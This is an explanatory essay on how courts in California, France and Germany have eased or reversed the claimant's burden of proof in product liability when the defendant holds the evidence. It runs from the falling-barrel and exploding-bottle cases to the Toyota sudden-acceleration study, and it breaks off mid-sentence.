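# Reversing the burden of proof in product liability when only the defendant holds the evidence

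## What an injured person must prove, and how a court can shift the burden

Product liability law determines when the maker or seller of a product must pay for harm the product causes. The person who brings the claim (the claimant, or plaintiff in the United States) normally has to prove it. Someone who believes that a car accelerated by itself, or that a bottle burst without being knocked, must bring evidence of what went wrong. A claimant who cannot do so loses, even if the product was defective.

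This works fairly well when both sides can examine the evidence, such as a broken ladder, but badly when the evidence consists of factory records, test results or software that only the manufacturer holds. Since the nineteenth century courts have sometimes responded by letting the claimant prove less or by making the defendant prove more, and legislatures have done the same. People tend to call all of these techniques "shifting the burden of proof", although several leave the burden on the claimant.

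### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence claim rests on the defendant's carelessness. For example, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a standard instruction that judges read to juries, requires the claimant to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. If the same harm would have happened without the negligence, the claim fails for lack of causation.

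Strict liability does not depend on the defendant having been careless. The claimant must instead prove that the product was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. For a manufacturing defect, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025) requires proof that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that the product had the defect when it left the defendant's possession, and that the defect was a substantial factor in causing harm. Article 4 of the European Union's 1985 product liability directive similarly requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a successor directive will govern products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

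Strict liability makes the manufacturer's diligence irrelevant, but the claimant still has to show that the product was defective. How hard that is depends on the type of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, and one can often find it by comparing the product with other units of the same model. A design defect is present in every unit, so the parties have to argue instead about what other designs were feasible and what they would have cost, which manufacturers know and customers generally do not.

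### Burden, evidence and standard

The burden of proof determines which party loses on a point if the evidence leaves it undecided. Under section 500 of the California Evidence Code, each party must prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence. The claimant must therefore prove that the product was defective, while a manufacturer who blames the accident on misuse must prove the misuse.

Section 110 of the California Evidence Code (2025) defines the burden of producing evidence as the obligation to introduce enough evidence to avoid a ruling against oneself on the issue. This burden starts with the party who has the burden of proof. After that, it falls on whichever party would lose the issue if no more evidence were introduced, so it can shift between the parties during a trial while the burden of proof stays with the same party.

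The standard of proof is how sure the court must be. The default in section 115 of the California Evidence Code is a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more probable than not. Let *p* be the court's estimate, after hearing both sides, of the probability of a defect. A claimant who has the burden of proof wins if *p* is greater than 0.5. If the manufacturer has the burden instead, the claimant also wins when *p* is exactly 0.5, and in theory that is the only case in which moving the burden changes the result. In practice, the burden matters because evidence is often missing. When a court has heard nothing useful about a point, it finds the point unproved rather than estimating a probability, and the party with the burden loses.

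### The barrel of flour

The best-known remedy for missing evidence began with an accident in Liverpool. *The Law of Falling Objects* (Webb, 2007) recounts that on 18 July 1863 Joseph Byrne was walking past Abel Boadle's flour shop when a barrel fell from the storeroom above and struck his shoulder, leaving him permanently lame. Byrne sued for negligence. One witness had seen the barrel strike him and another had seen it falling, but neither knew why it fell. The trial judge ruled that a jury would have no evidence of negligence to consider, and Byrne lost.

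On appeal, Boadle's counsel argued that the men lowering the barrel might have been using the utmost care, or might have been the buyer's men. He also warned that it was dangerous to let presumption replace proof, because a jury would sympathize with the victim. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, the Court of Exchequer rejected these arguments and awarded Byrne his £50. Chief Baron Pollock said that the phrase *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", applies to some accidents. He reasoned that barrels do not roll out of warehouses without some negligence, and that it would be "preposterous" to make the victim call witnesses from the warehouse to prove it. If Boadle had an innocent explanation, he could prove it. Baron Bramwell said that Byrne had no means of finding out what had happened, while Boadle, who knew, "does not think fit to tell the jury". The judges accepted that many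 other accidents raise no presumption of negligence.

It was unclear from the start how far this moved the burden. The law reporter's summary puts the burden of disproving negligence on the defendant. Baron Channell spoke more cautiously of evidence that would entitle Byrne to a verdict if nobody answered it. Webb found that later courts have read *res ipsa loquitur* as a conclusion the jury may draw, as one it must draw unless the defendant answers, and as a true transfer of the burden of proof. William Prosser, a leading American scholar of accident law, complained in 1936 that the phrase "means no one thing—in short it means nothing". Most American states have settled on the first reading, and few people still defend the transfer.

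### The exploding bottle

In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the California Supreme Court applied *res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine from Byrne's barrel case, to a mass-produced product. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles from a case to a refrigerator when one broke in her hand and cut her to the muscle. The bottles had been in the restaurant for at least thirty-six hours. Another employee threw the pieces away. One of the bottling company's drivers testified that he had seen other bottles explode but didn't know why. Escola admitted that she could show no specific act of negligence and relied entirely on *res ipsa loquitur*.

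The doctrine applied only if the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury and accidents of that kind do not ordinarily happen without negligence. The company had delivered the bottle a day and a half earlier, so it no longer had control when Escola was injured. The court held that control at the time of the alleged negligence was enough, provided Escola showed that the bottle's condition had not changed since delivery and that she had handled it carefully. She did not have to rule out every remote possibility that the bottle had been damaged after delivery.

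The court then inferred that the bottle was defective when the bottler delivered it, because sound bottles do not ordinarily explode when handled carefully. It also inferred that the defect pointed to negligence, whether the bottle held too much gas or the glass was weak. The bottler alone had filled the bottle, and overfilling does not ordinarily happen without carelessness. If the glass was weak, the bottler should have noticed. On this point the court relied on an engineer from the glassmaker, who testified that it tested about one bottle in 600 at 450 pounds per square inch for a full minute, when the normal pressure was below 50, and that its tests were "pretty near" infallible. This testimony hurt the bottler because hidden flaws were unlikely to get past such tests, so any flaw in a new bottle was probably one that an inspector could see. If flaws developed later in used bottles, the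 bottler should have tested those bottles again before refilling them, or stopped reusing them.

### From a permitted inference to a full reversal

Escola received the weakest form of help, a permitted inference, which is a conclusion that a court or jury may draw from proven facts but need not draw. The company had answered with evidence that it regulated the gas pressure and inspected the glass at several stages, and the California Supreme Court left the jury to decide whether this dispelled the inference. The inference met Escola's burden of producing evidence, the obstacle that had stopped Byrne at trial, but she still carried the burden of proof to the end.

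An adverse inference goes a little further, because it draws on the defendant's conduct after the accident as well as on the accident. The court infers something unfavorable to a party because that party withheld, destroyed or failed to keep evidence. Escola could not have used it because restaurant staff, not the bottler, had disposed of the glass. If the company's driver had collected the pieces and the company had then lost them, the jury might have inferred that they would have shown a flaw. The same reasoning underlies Bramwell's remark about Boadle's silence and modern disputes over missing crash data from cars.

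A third technique is to lower the standard of proof. Suppose the jurors had thought it 40 per cent likely that the bottle was defective on delivery and 60 per cent likely that somebody had knocked it in the restaurant. Escola would lose under the ordinary standard, even if the company had the burden of proof, because the company's version is more probable. She would win only if the standard were below "more likely than not", such as a substantial possibility. The ranking is therefore rough, because a low enough standard can let a claimant win where the stronger-looking devices would not. The EU's 2024 directive draws on this technique for claimants who face excessive difficulties. According to a summary by the news site EUbusiness, a court may ask them to prove only that a defect was likely.

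Under a rebuttable presumption, once the claimant proves certain facts, the court must draw a particular conclusion unless the other side disproves it. The California Evidence Code (2009) also recognises a weaker version, which affects only the burden of producing evidence and disappears once the defendant brings evidence that could support the opposite finding. Section 646 of the Code has put *res ipsa loquitur* in this weaker class since 1970. If *Escola* were tried under that section, the company's testimony about its pressure checks and inspections would remove the presumption. The jurors would again have only a permitted inference, meaning that they "may, but are not required to" find negligence, in the words of the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 417. Special Doctrines* (2025). The bottler would lose automatically only if it offered no evidence. Under a presumption that also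 moves the burden of proof, the bottler would have to persuade the jurors that it had probably been careful, and Escola would win if they were undecided.

Under a full reversal, the claimant does not have to prove anything on the disputed point. Escola would prove that the company's bottle had cut her hand, and the company would have to prove that the bottle was sound when it left the plant. She would not need to show that she had handled it gently or that nobody had kicked the crate. Because the pieces had been thrown away, the company had almost no evidence about this bottle beyond what it could say about its bottles in general, so the reversal would probably have decided the case in her favour.

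California adopted a reversal of this sort for product designs in 1978. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, the California Supreme Court held that once a claimant proves that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court said it was shifting the burden of proof itself, because the feasibility and cost of other designs are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". This rule would not have helped Escola, because it applies to design defects and the court cited her bottle as a typical manufacturing defect, the one in ten thousand that explodes without explanation.

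### Who can find the cause

In a separate opinion in *Escola*, Justice Roger Traynor agreed that Escola should win but called the majority's route "needlessly circuitous". He argued that a manufacturer can defeat an inference of negligence by proving it took proper care, and that an injured person can rarely refute that proof or "identify the cause of the defect" because they know far less than the manufacturer about how the product is made. If juries may find for the claimant whatever the evidence of care, he reasoned, the manufacturer is in effect already liable without negligence. Traynor wanted courts to impose that liability openly, and California's courts did so in 1963.

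Strict liability removes the second of the majority's two steps in Escola's case, so the inspections no longer matter. She must still prove the first, that the bottle was defective on delivery, and Traynor himself would have excluded injuries that nobody can trace to the product as it reached the market. This is fairly easy to prove for a soda bottle, because everybody knows that sound bottles do not burst in the hand. Common knowledge is much less helpful for showing that a pacemaker or a car's software was defective.

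Traynor also noticed two reasons why manufacturing evidence can be out of reach. Processes are often trade secrets, and even an open process may be "beyond the ken of the general public". Seven decades later, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), Burrell found the same two obstacles in computer algorithms and called them secrecy and technical illiteracy. She added a third, the opacity that arises from machine learning itself, in which a program derives its own rules from large amounts of data. Expertise does not remove this third obstacle, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) describes as a basic mismatch between human understanding and the workings of the algorithm.

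These obstacles call for different remedies. If the defendant holds the evidence, a court can order disclosure, the handover of evidence from one party to the other. If the claimant has the documents but cannot understand them, disclosure alone achieves little, and the claimant also needs an expert and the money to pay one. If nobody can explain what the machine did, neither remedy will establish the cause. *Escola* involved a small version of this last problem, because with the glass gone, nobody could tell whether excess gas or a weak bottle was to blame. The court did not need to know, because the company would have been responsible either way. When a machine injures someone, however, there is often a rival explanation that would not make the company responsible, usually the claimant's own mistake.

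The usual justification for *res ipsa loquitur*, which Wilkinson restates in the *Daily Journal*, is that the defendant often has access to the main evidence of the true cause and the injured person does not. This applies very well when the defendant keeps the evidence secret, and fairly well when the evidence is complex. It does not obviously apply when the manufacturer doesn't know the cause either, because pressure to explain can't produce an explanation the manufacturer doesn't have. One reply is that the manufacturer chose to sell a product it could not explain, and could have tested it more or built it to record more. The other is Traynor's argument that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost over its customers, while the loss may overwhelm the injured person. Traynor's argument would support making manufacturers pay even if both sides had the same evidence.

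## The first rulings against defendants who alone knew what happened

Gladys Escola knew what object had cut her, but later in 1944 the California Supreme Court heard the case of a man who could identify neither what had injured him nor who was responsible, because he had been under anaesthetic. French and German courts faced similar gaps in the evidence in cases about damage caused by lorries, gas cylinders, vaccines and bottles, and they went further than California did. But the three jurisdictions moved different parts of the claimant's burden and gave different reasons for doing so.

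### The patient under anaesthetic

Joseph Ybarra, the claimant in the California Supreme Court case *Ybarra v. Spangard*, entered hospital in October 1939 after Dr Tilley diagnosed appendicitis. Dr Spangard was to operate, and Dr Swift owned the hospital. The anaesthetist, Dr Reser, pulled Ybarra to the head of the operating table and, according to Ybarra, laid him back against two hard objects about an inch below his neck. Ybarra then lost consciousness. He woke early the next morning with a sharp pain between his neck and right shoulder, where he had never had trouble before. The pain spread down the arm, the muscles around the shoulder wasted away, and he could no longer lift or rotate the arm. One doctor who examined him blamed pressure or strain applied between the shoulder and the neck. Another agreed that an injury, not disease, had caused the paralysis.

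Ybarra sued the doctors and nurses who had looked after him, and the trial judge dismissed the case without requiring them to answer it. On appeal, the defendants accused him of trying to fix liability on them "en masse". They pointed out that some of them did not work for the others, that the harm could have come from any of several people or objects, and that Ybarra could not show who had controlled which. This was a good argument under the usual conditions of *res ipsa loquitur*, which include the defendant's exclusive control of whatever caused the harm.

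The court responded by appealing to the doctrine's purpose. It quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore for the usual justification, the defendant's better access to the evidence, which applies even more strongly to an unconscious patient than to a pedestrian under a falling barrel. If Ybarra had to identify the careless person himself, he would recover only if the staff chose to tell him. The court added that if the law did require this, judges would have to impose liability without negligence on anyone who treats patients under anaesthetic. It also observed that courts had already relaxed the requirement of exclusive control. *Escola* concerned a bottle that had left the bottler's possession, and other rulings had applied the doctrine to collisions between two vehicles with different drivers.

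Every defendant who had controlled Ybarra's body, or the instruments that might have hurt him, therefore had a "burden of initial explanation". Ybarra still had to prove that he had an unusual injury to a healthy part of his body that nobody was treating, and that an outside force had caused it while he lay unconscious in the hospital. The ruling would not have helped a patient who complained that the appendectomy itself had gone badly. The court declined to say how far its reasoning applied beyond medical treatment. The California Supreme Court later approved the same approach in another medical case, brought by a woman who went in to have a wart and her tonsils removed. An explosion occurred above her face while the surgeon was cauterising the wound.

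A duty to explain is a burden of producing evidence, so in theory the burden of proof stayed with Ybarra. The retrial suggests that this distinction did little to help the defendants. According to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949), a judge sitting without a jury found against all the defendants, who all appealed. Those who had attended Ybarra testified that they saw nothing happen that could have injured his shoulder. The appeal court upheld the judgment because the trial judge did not have to believe these denials and could give more weight to the inference from the injury itself.

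An innocent defendant, though, may have nothing to tell. A nurse who sat by Ybarra's bed and noticed nothing can only say so, and the second appeal shows that this does not clear her. Suppose that exactly one of the five people who handled Ybarra was careless and that the evidence does not distinguish between them. Each then has a 20 per cent chance of being the careless one, far below what a claimant ordinarily needs to prove. Three of the five (the anaesthetist and two nurses) worked for Dr Swift, the hospital's owner, who had to answer for his employees' negligence, so the probability that he is liable is 60 per cent. Ordinary reasoning about probabilities would therefore justify a judgment against Swift but not against the nurse. A judgment against her makes sense only as a way of putting pressure on whoever does know what happened to speak.

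The threat of shared liability helps if, say, a nurse saw the anaesthetist wedge the patient against a metal brace, because she has a reason to mention it if she might otherwise pay for a colleague's mistake. If Ybarra lay in a bad position for an hour and nobody noticed, the defendants have no information to give, and the innocent pay along with the guilty. The California Supreme Court had expected some defendants to be "found liable and others absolved" at trial, but the trial in Ybarra's own case did not separate them.

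The objection is much weaker against a manufacturer. If a company is liable for the mistakes of everyone in its plant, it doesn't matter which employee made the mistake, and no individual worker has to pay the damages.

### A lorry and a clause from 1804

French law developed a stronger rule, based on responsibility for the thing that caused the damage. Under the Code civil's *Article 1384* (2011), people are responsible for harm they cause themselves and for harm caused by those they must answer for or by things in their custody (*garde*). The drafters of 1804 meant the words about things only to introduce specific cases covered later in the Code, so someone injured by a machine had to rely on another article and prove that a person had been at fault.

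In the late nineteenth century, some French scholars argued that the owner of a thing should be liable for the harm it caused, regardless of fault. A course published by UNJF, a French provider of online legal teaching, traces the success of this idea to the *Teffaine* ruling of 1896, in which the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, applied the clause to a boiler explosion that had killed a mechanic. Two years later, Parliament moved workplace accidents into a separate scheme, but the courts kept arguing about how the clause applied to other cases.

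The Cour de cassation settled the main question on 13 February 1930, in a case about a lorry that had run over a girl named Lise Jand'heur. According to *Jurisprudence jandheur*, a teaching note on mafr.fr, fault had become very difficult to prove once machines were causing so much of the harm. The court held that article 1384 creates a "presumption of responsibility" against whoever has custody of an inanimate thing that has injured someone. The custodian can escape liability only by proving pure accident, *force majeure* (an overwhelming event) or another outside cause for which they are not to blame. Proving that they did nothing wrong, or that the cause of the accident is still unknown, is not enough.

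French courts had previously spoken of a presumption of fault. In *Montagnier v. Leydon*, an 1885 case about harm done by an animal, the Cour de cassation used that phrase but allowed only two defences, pure accident or a mistake by the injured person. An owner who proved that he had taken perfect care would still lose, which is odd if the law presumes fault. The 1930 wording removed this inconsistency by presuming responsibility instead. That presumption does not concern how the defendant behaved, so evidence of good behaviour cannot rebut it. In substance, it is a form of strict liability with limited defences.

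Lise Jand'heur's side therefore had to prove her injury, the lorry's part in causing it, and the defendant's custody of the lorry. Custody can be the difficult part to prove. In the *Franck* case of 1941, which another UNJF course summarises, the Cour de cassation defined the custodian as the person who has the use, direction and control of the thing. A thief had taken Dr Franck's car and killed someone with it, and the court decided that Franck no longer had custody of the car, although he still owned it.

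The Cour de cassation has also been strict about what counts as an outside cause. *Cass. Civ. 2 avril 1997.n°95 16.531* (1997) concerned a two-year-old boy injured by a lift in a Paris apartment building. The appeal court had rejected his parents' claim because it considered the sole cause of the accident to be his mother's carelessness in not keeping him at the back of the lift, away from the door. The Cour de cassation found this insufficient. The company in charge of the lift could avoid paying only if the cause was something it could neither have foreseen nor resisted, and a small child standing near a lift door is hard to describe that way.

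Legislation has since narrowed the rule. Under a later paragraph of article 1384, outsiders harmed by a fire that starts in someone's building or belongings must prove fault, which is a serious gap for anyone whose neighbour's appliance catches fire. France passed a separate law on traffic accidents in 1985, which would now cover a case like Jand'heur's, and another on defective products in 1998. The general rule still covers everything else, now as article 1242, and a third UNJF course cites a February 2024 ruling for the same presumption.

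### Custody of what is inside

The *Franck* definition works well for a stolen car but is awkward for a sealed object, because the person holding it can direct where it goes but cannot control what happens inside. In January 1956 the Cour de cassation considered this problem in a case about an oxygen cylinder that had exploded after leaving the company that filled it. The lower court had treated custody as passing with the cylinder. The Cour de cassation disagreed and held that judges should look at the particular nature of the container and ask whether the person in possession had the power to supervise and control all of its elements. If not, the company might have kept custody even though it no longer had the cylinder.

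Lawyers now describe this as a division between custody of a thing's structure and custody of its handling. The Fifth Circuit (1995), a US federal appeals court applying Louisiana's French-influenced law, described one custodian as responsible for damage that results from the object's behaviour and the other for damage that results from its defects. A delivery man who drops a cylinder on somebody's foot is responsible as custodian of its handling. If the cylinder explodes because of a flaw in the metal, whoever had custody of its structure, often the manufacturer, is responsible.

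In the remaining case, nobody can tell whether the fault was in the handling or in the structure. The Cour de cassation's *Dame Pouyanne v. Société anonyme Volcker* (1981) arose from an accident very like Escola's. A bottle of cider exploded in the shop where Mlle Tauzia (later Mme Pouyanne) worked, and she sued Volcker, which had supplied the cider. The appeal court in Pau dismissed her claim because she was the only witness and had only her own word that the explosion was spontaneous. The Cour de cassation quashed the decision. It held that a full cider bottle is dangerous by its nature, so she did not have to address possible causes outside the bottle, and that the Pau judges had reversed the burden of proof by requiring her to do so.

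Escola, by contrast, had to account for what had happened to her bottle since delivery. According to an October 2004 commentary published with the English translation of *Pouyanne*, French courts assume an inherent defect when the exact origin of the harm cannot be established, and the custodian of the structure must prove otherwise. French courts thus presume both the defect and its location in the manufacturer's part of the product, which is more than either the California or the German courts presumed for their claimants.

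This generous rule covers few products. In November 2003 the Cour de cassation limited the division of custody to things with "a dangerous dynamism of their own" or some other internal dynamism, and to harm caused by an internal defect. Pressurised bottles and gas cylinders are the standard examples. Some scholars consider the distinction obsolete since the product liability law of 1998. According to the 2004 commentary, courts assume that the same person has both kinds of custody except in rare cases.

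### Four thousand chickens

Unlike the French court, the German Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) refused to impose liability without fault on manufacturers. In its 1968 fowl pest decision (*Hühnerpest*), it held that only the legislature could do so. But it gave the claimant most of what she wanted by requiring the manufacturer to prove that it was not at fault.

On 19 November 1963, a vet vaccinated a chicken farmer's birds against fowl pest. A few days later the disease broke out among them. More than 4,000 chickens died, and the farmer had to slaughter over 100 more. The disease also broke out at about the same time on other farms that had used vaccine from the same batch. A public institute had inspected the batch in October, but the manufacturer bottled it afterwards, filling the larger bottles by hand in a closed room under ultraviolet light. When two public laboratories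 examined bottles from the batch, they found bacteria and live virus.

The lower court had allowed the farmer to rely on the vet's contract with the manufacturer, under which the manufacturer would have been liable for its employees' mistakes. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected this because the vet had bought the vaccine for his own practice and the farmer was not a party to the sale. That left her with an ordinary negligence claim under the German Civil Code, which normally requires the claimant to prove fault. The lower court had thought that an employee had probably made a mistake, but it had found no fault proved against the company itself.

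She still had to prove that the vaccine was defective when the company delivered it and that the defect had caused the outbreak. The laboratory findings supplied most of this proof. The company's own expert, Professor E, explained that bacteria had very probably entered when the vaccine was poured by hand, and that virus killed with formaldehyde can become active again under certain conditions. The lower court concluded that the bacteria had reactivated the virus, noting that the uncontaminated part of the batch had done no damage.

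Once she had proved this much, the company had to prove that it was not at fault. German courts had already been helping claimants with a weaker device, similar to the inference in *Escola*. They would infer bad organisation in the factory from a chain of events that, in ordinary experience, points to it. But a manufacturer could defeat this inference by showing that the defect might also have arisen innocently, usually with evidence about its own operations that the claimant could not check. The Bundesgerichtshof decided that a possible innocent explanation was no longer enough, and that the company had to prove it had taken proper care.

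The court relied partly on the manufacturer's better knowledge of its own operations. A manufacturer organises its production and supervises the finished goods, while the size of the business and the complexity of its chemical or biological processes make it "practically impossible" for an outsider to find the cause of a defect. The claimant cannot tell whether managers were negligent, a worker made a mistake, there was a one-off breakdown, or the defect was unforeseeable given the state of science. The court also considered the possibility that the manufacturer could not explain the defect either. It reasoned that an unknown cause within the manufacturer's area of operations also falls within its area of risk, so the manufacturer should bear the consequences of failing to explain it.

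The company failed to explain itself, largely because of its own expert. Professor E described pouring by hand as an older method that was "tolerable" but needed improvement. He recommended a better clean bench, dry sterilisers, gauges to confirm that the steriliser reached the right temperature and pressure, and dishes of agar or blood left out in the filling room to test the air for germs. He nevertheless concluded that the company had not been careless. The judges drew the opposite conclusion from his recommendations, reasoning that anyone who makes vaccine from a live virus must aim for the highest possible safety, that the improvements were neither technically nor financially excessive, and that they might have kept the dangerous bottles off the market.

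A company seems unlikely to win under this approach when the cause remains unknown, since almost any production line could be better and a judge can usually say that some improvement might have helped. The result is close to the strict liability that the court had just declined to create, except that the company can still defend itself by showing that its precautions were as good as anyone could reasonably demand, a defence that mattered in the later bottle cases.

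The Bundesgerichtshof left open whether the rule should apply to family firms and other small businesses whose processes are easy to follow. In 1991 it extended the rule to a restaurant where wedding guests had caught salmonella. It again gave the claimant's difficulty in getting evidence as the reason for reversing the burden of proof, although a restaurant kitchen is much easier for an outsider to understand than a vaccine plant.

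### The lemonade bottle

The chicken farmer could prove that the vaccine was already bad when it left the factory because unopened bottles from the same batch were available for testing. Someone injured by an exploding bottle has only that bottle to examine. If it was reusable, it had passed through shops, cellars and other people's hands, and may have cracked after it last left the bottler. The fowl pest ruling does not help this claimant, who must still prove that the product was defective on delivery.

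The Bundesgerichtshof ruled on this problem on 7 June 1988 in a case about a drinks company that filled reusable bottles made by another firm. One of its lemonade bottles exploded and injured the claimant's eyes. According to the summary in the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, the claimant could not rely on the usual inference from experience, because the bottle might have been damaged after it went on sale. But the court held that where a defect of that kind typically arises while the product is under the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer has to show that it arose later and must be able to produce data about this. The ruling rests on what German lawyers call the *Befundsicherungspflicht*, or duty to secure findings. A bottler that has not checked whether its bottles are sound bears the risk that their condition can no longer be established.

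In December 1992 the court clarified that the bottler needed a control procedure that establishes the physical condition of each bottle and, as far as technically possible, keeps every faulty one out of further use. Some commentators had understood the duty as one of record-keeping, as its name suggests, but the bottler did not have to list the result of every check, as modern logging duties might require of a machine. A maker with poor inspections is therefore in breach even if it carefully files the results, and one with excellent inspections may comply without keeping an archive.

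The Bundesgerichtshof's *BGH 129, 353* (1995) shows how demanding this can be. A nine-year-old girl was fetching mineral water from her parents' cellar when a bottle exploded, and splinters reduced the sight in her left eye to 60 per cent. A state materials laboratory found a chip about four millimetres wide where the glass had broken. The bottler's staff inspected the bottles by eye at several points, an electronic machine shone a beam through each one, and a pressure chamber subjected them to 5 bar, a third more than the pressure of the filled bottle. The lower courts accepted that this was the state of the art and that a few cracked bottles will always get through.

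The Bundesgerichtshof examined each station on the line. The electronic machine could detect damage only at the base and the neck, so human inspectors had to find damage anywhere else on the bottle. They handled 15,000 bottles an hour, or about four a second, and also had to check the filling, the label and the cleanliness. The court thought it highly unlikely that they would notice a chip a few millimetres wide. It also wanted an expert to say whether testing at 5 bar was enough, given that bottlers tested standard bottles of thinner glass at 5.5 to 6 bar and still missed some that were liable to explode. The test had to reduce the risk significantly, but it did not have to catch every bad bottle.

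The court sent this part of the case back for a new decision, with instructions on the burden of proof. If the bottler had breached its duty, it would have to prove that the chip appeared during transport or in the family's house. If it could not, it would be liable even if the cause was a hairline crack elsewhere on the bottle. If the bottle had no chip and had burst because of an invisible crack, and the pressure test had been adequate, the bottler would owe nothing for the girl's pain and suffering. According to the headnotes reprinted by DGUV, the association of Germany's public accident insurers, a failure to check "can" reverse the burden of proving whose sphere the damage arose in.

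This inquiry concerned only compensation for pain and suffering, for which German law then required fault. The girl could claim her financial losses under the strict liability statute that Germany had passed in 1989 to implement the European directive. Under that statute, the bottler had to prove that the bottle was sound when it went on sale, however good its inspections were, and it had not done so. It also could not rely on the development risk defence, which covers dangers that science could not have revealed at the time. The danger of glass bottles cracking was already well known, and the court confined the defence to design flaws.

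### Control, knowledge and the duty to find out

The French courts justify their presumption by control, so they need not ask who knows what, and a custodian who is as baffled as the victim is still liable. This makes control the most useful of the three reasons when even the manufacturer cannot explain its machine. But control over a product is divided once the customer takes it home. A driver has the use, direction and control of a car, so when the car injures its own driver, the *Jand'heur* presumption applies to the victim. The presumption applies to the manufacturer only through custody of the structure, which the French courts have restricted to a small class of things.

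The *Ybarra* court shifted the burden because of what the defendants knew, and the German court started from the same reason in the fowl pest judgment. The second *Ybarra* appeal looks harsh because some of the defendants apparently did not know what had happened. The German court avoided this difficulty by assigning unexplained causes to the manufacturer's area of risk, which is no longer an argument from knowledge. A manufacturer that must pay even when nobody could explain what went wrong in its production is paying because it is responsible for that production, which is close to the French reason. The German rule presumes less, however, because it covers only fault, and the claimant must still prove the defect and the causal link.

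The duty to secure findings concerns ignorance that the manufacturer could have avoided. Unlike an adverse inference, it applies even to a bottler that never inspected its bottles and so has not hidden or destroyed any evidence. It also encourages manufacturers to test. If courts shifted the burden only onto defendants who have evidence, a cautious company might prefer not to collect any, whereas under the 1988 rule a company keeps the burden on the claimant by testing carefully. The duty covers only flaws that a feasible check would have found. For other flaws, such as the invisible crack, the claimant must again prove where the damage arose.

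Both German rules also apply only when something was wrong with the product. The chicken farmer could show this because laboratories found live virus in leftover bottles, and the girl had broken glass for an expert to examine. If a car speeds away by itself but its pedals, cables and electronics all work normally when an engineer tests them the next day, the driver has no such physical evidence of a defect.

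## Toyota's sudden acceleration: inferring a defect nobody could find

Drivers in this position can sometimes rely on the malfunction doctrine, an American rule that lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. Its best-known version is section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and professors. Each state's courts decide whether to adopt it. The doctrine suits tyres and power saws, which fail in ways most people understand. In 2013, lawsuits against Toyota tested whether the same reasoning could work for software.

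### Section 3 and its two conditions

The claimant must show that the accident was "of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and that, in her particular case, it was not solely the result of other causes, such as bad driving, a botched repair or wear. If she shows both, the jury may infer that a defect present when the manufacturer sold the product caused her harm, even if she does not say what the defect was.

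One of the Restatement's illustrations concerns a car that has travelled only 300 miles. The driver feels something crack below the steering column, the wheel spins to the right and the car hits a wall. Her expert believes the steering was defective and lists four defects that could have caused the crash, but cannot say which one did. Suppose the expert gives each a 20 per cent chance of being the cause. No single defect is then more likely than not to have caused the crash, but there is an 80 per cent chance that one of them did, and the manufacturer is liable for any of the four. If the law required the driver to identify the specific defect, she would lose despite having proved that a defect probably caused the crash.

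Section 3 describes only what a jury "may" infer, so, like the rule in *Escola*, it does not reverse the burden of proof. Porter (2026) explained for the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* that the doctrine is a rule of evidence similar to *res ipsa loquitur*, and that the claimant must still prove every element of her claim. A manufacturer could call no witnesses and still win if the jurors did not find the inference convincing.

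Porter considered the doctrine more generous than *res ipsa loquitur* in one respect. Under *res ipsa loquitur*, a jury infers only that the defendant was negligent, usually with something still under its control, whereas a jury applying section 3 infers both that a defect caused the accident and that the defect existed before the sale, although many people may have handled the product since. The claimant therefore usually needs evidence against other explanations. She need not rule them out with certainty, but the jury must be able to find that a defect for which the manufacturer is responsible was the most likely cause. Courts consider the malfunction itself, expert evidence about possible causes, similar accidents and the product's age.

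Claimants have relied on the doctrine in suits over complex machines. Beglinger (2019) describes a patient who used it to sue the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot after surgeons had to finish the operation with conventional equipment. Some judges distrust the doctrine. In *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway*, a 2004 Texas case, Hecht accepted that circumstantial evidence can sometimes prove a defect but wrote that section 3 does not accurately restate Texas law.

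### What NASA looked for in Toyota's electronics

In the Toyotas at issue, sensors send the position of the accelerator pedal to a computer, which calculates how far to open the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. When one of these cars sped up unexpectedly, the pedal might have stuck, the electronics might have failed, or the driver might have pressed the wrong pedal.

In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States because their accelerator pedals could stick or catch on a floor mat. Members of Congress asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to find out whether the electronics could also cause sudden acceleration. NHTSA brought in engineers from NASA, and the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the results of their ten-month study in February 2011.

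The NASA engineers examined the electronic circuits and analysed more than 280,000 lines of software. At a NASA centre in Maryland, they tested mechanical parts that might open the throttle. In Michigan, they and NHTSA's engineers bombarded cars with electromagnetic radiation to see whether this caused malfunctions. NHTSA also checked at its Ohio test centre whether the failures the engineers had imagined could happen on a real road. About thirty NASA engineers took part, some part-time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA report likely to show no significant electronic defects in Toyota vehicles*.

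They found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous acceleration at high speed. The sticking pedals and the floor mats remained the only known causes. The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, said "The verdict is in" and declared that there was no electronic cause. NASA's engineers were more cautious. The Los Angeles Times' *Sudden acceleration in Toyota vehicles not an electronic issue, U.S. study finds* quoted the study's leader, Michael Kirsch, who thought an electronic cause unlikely but said that the study "can't say it's impossible". The engineers acknowledged in their report that it was "not realistic" to prove that the electronics could not cause sudden acceleration, and that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the ...".

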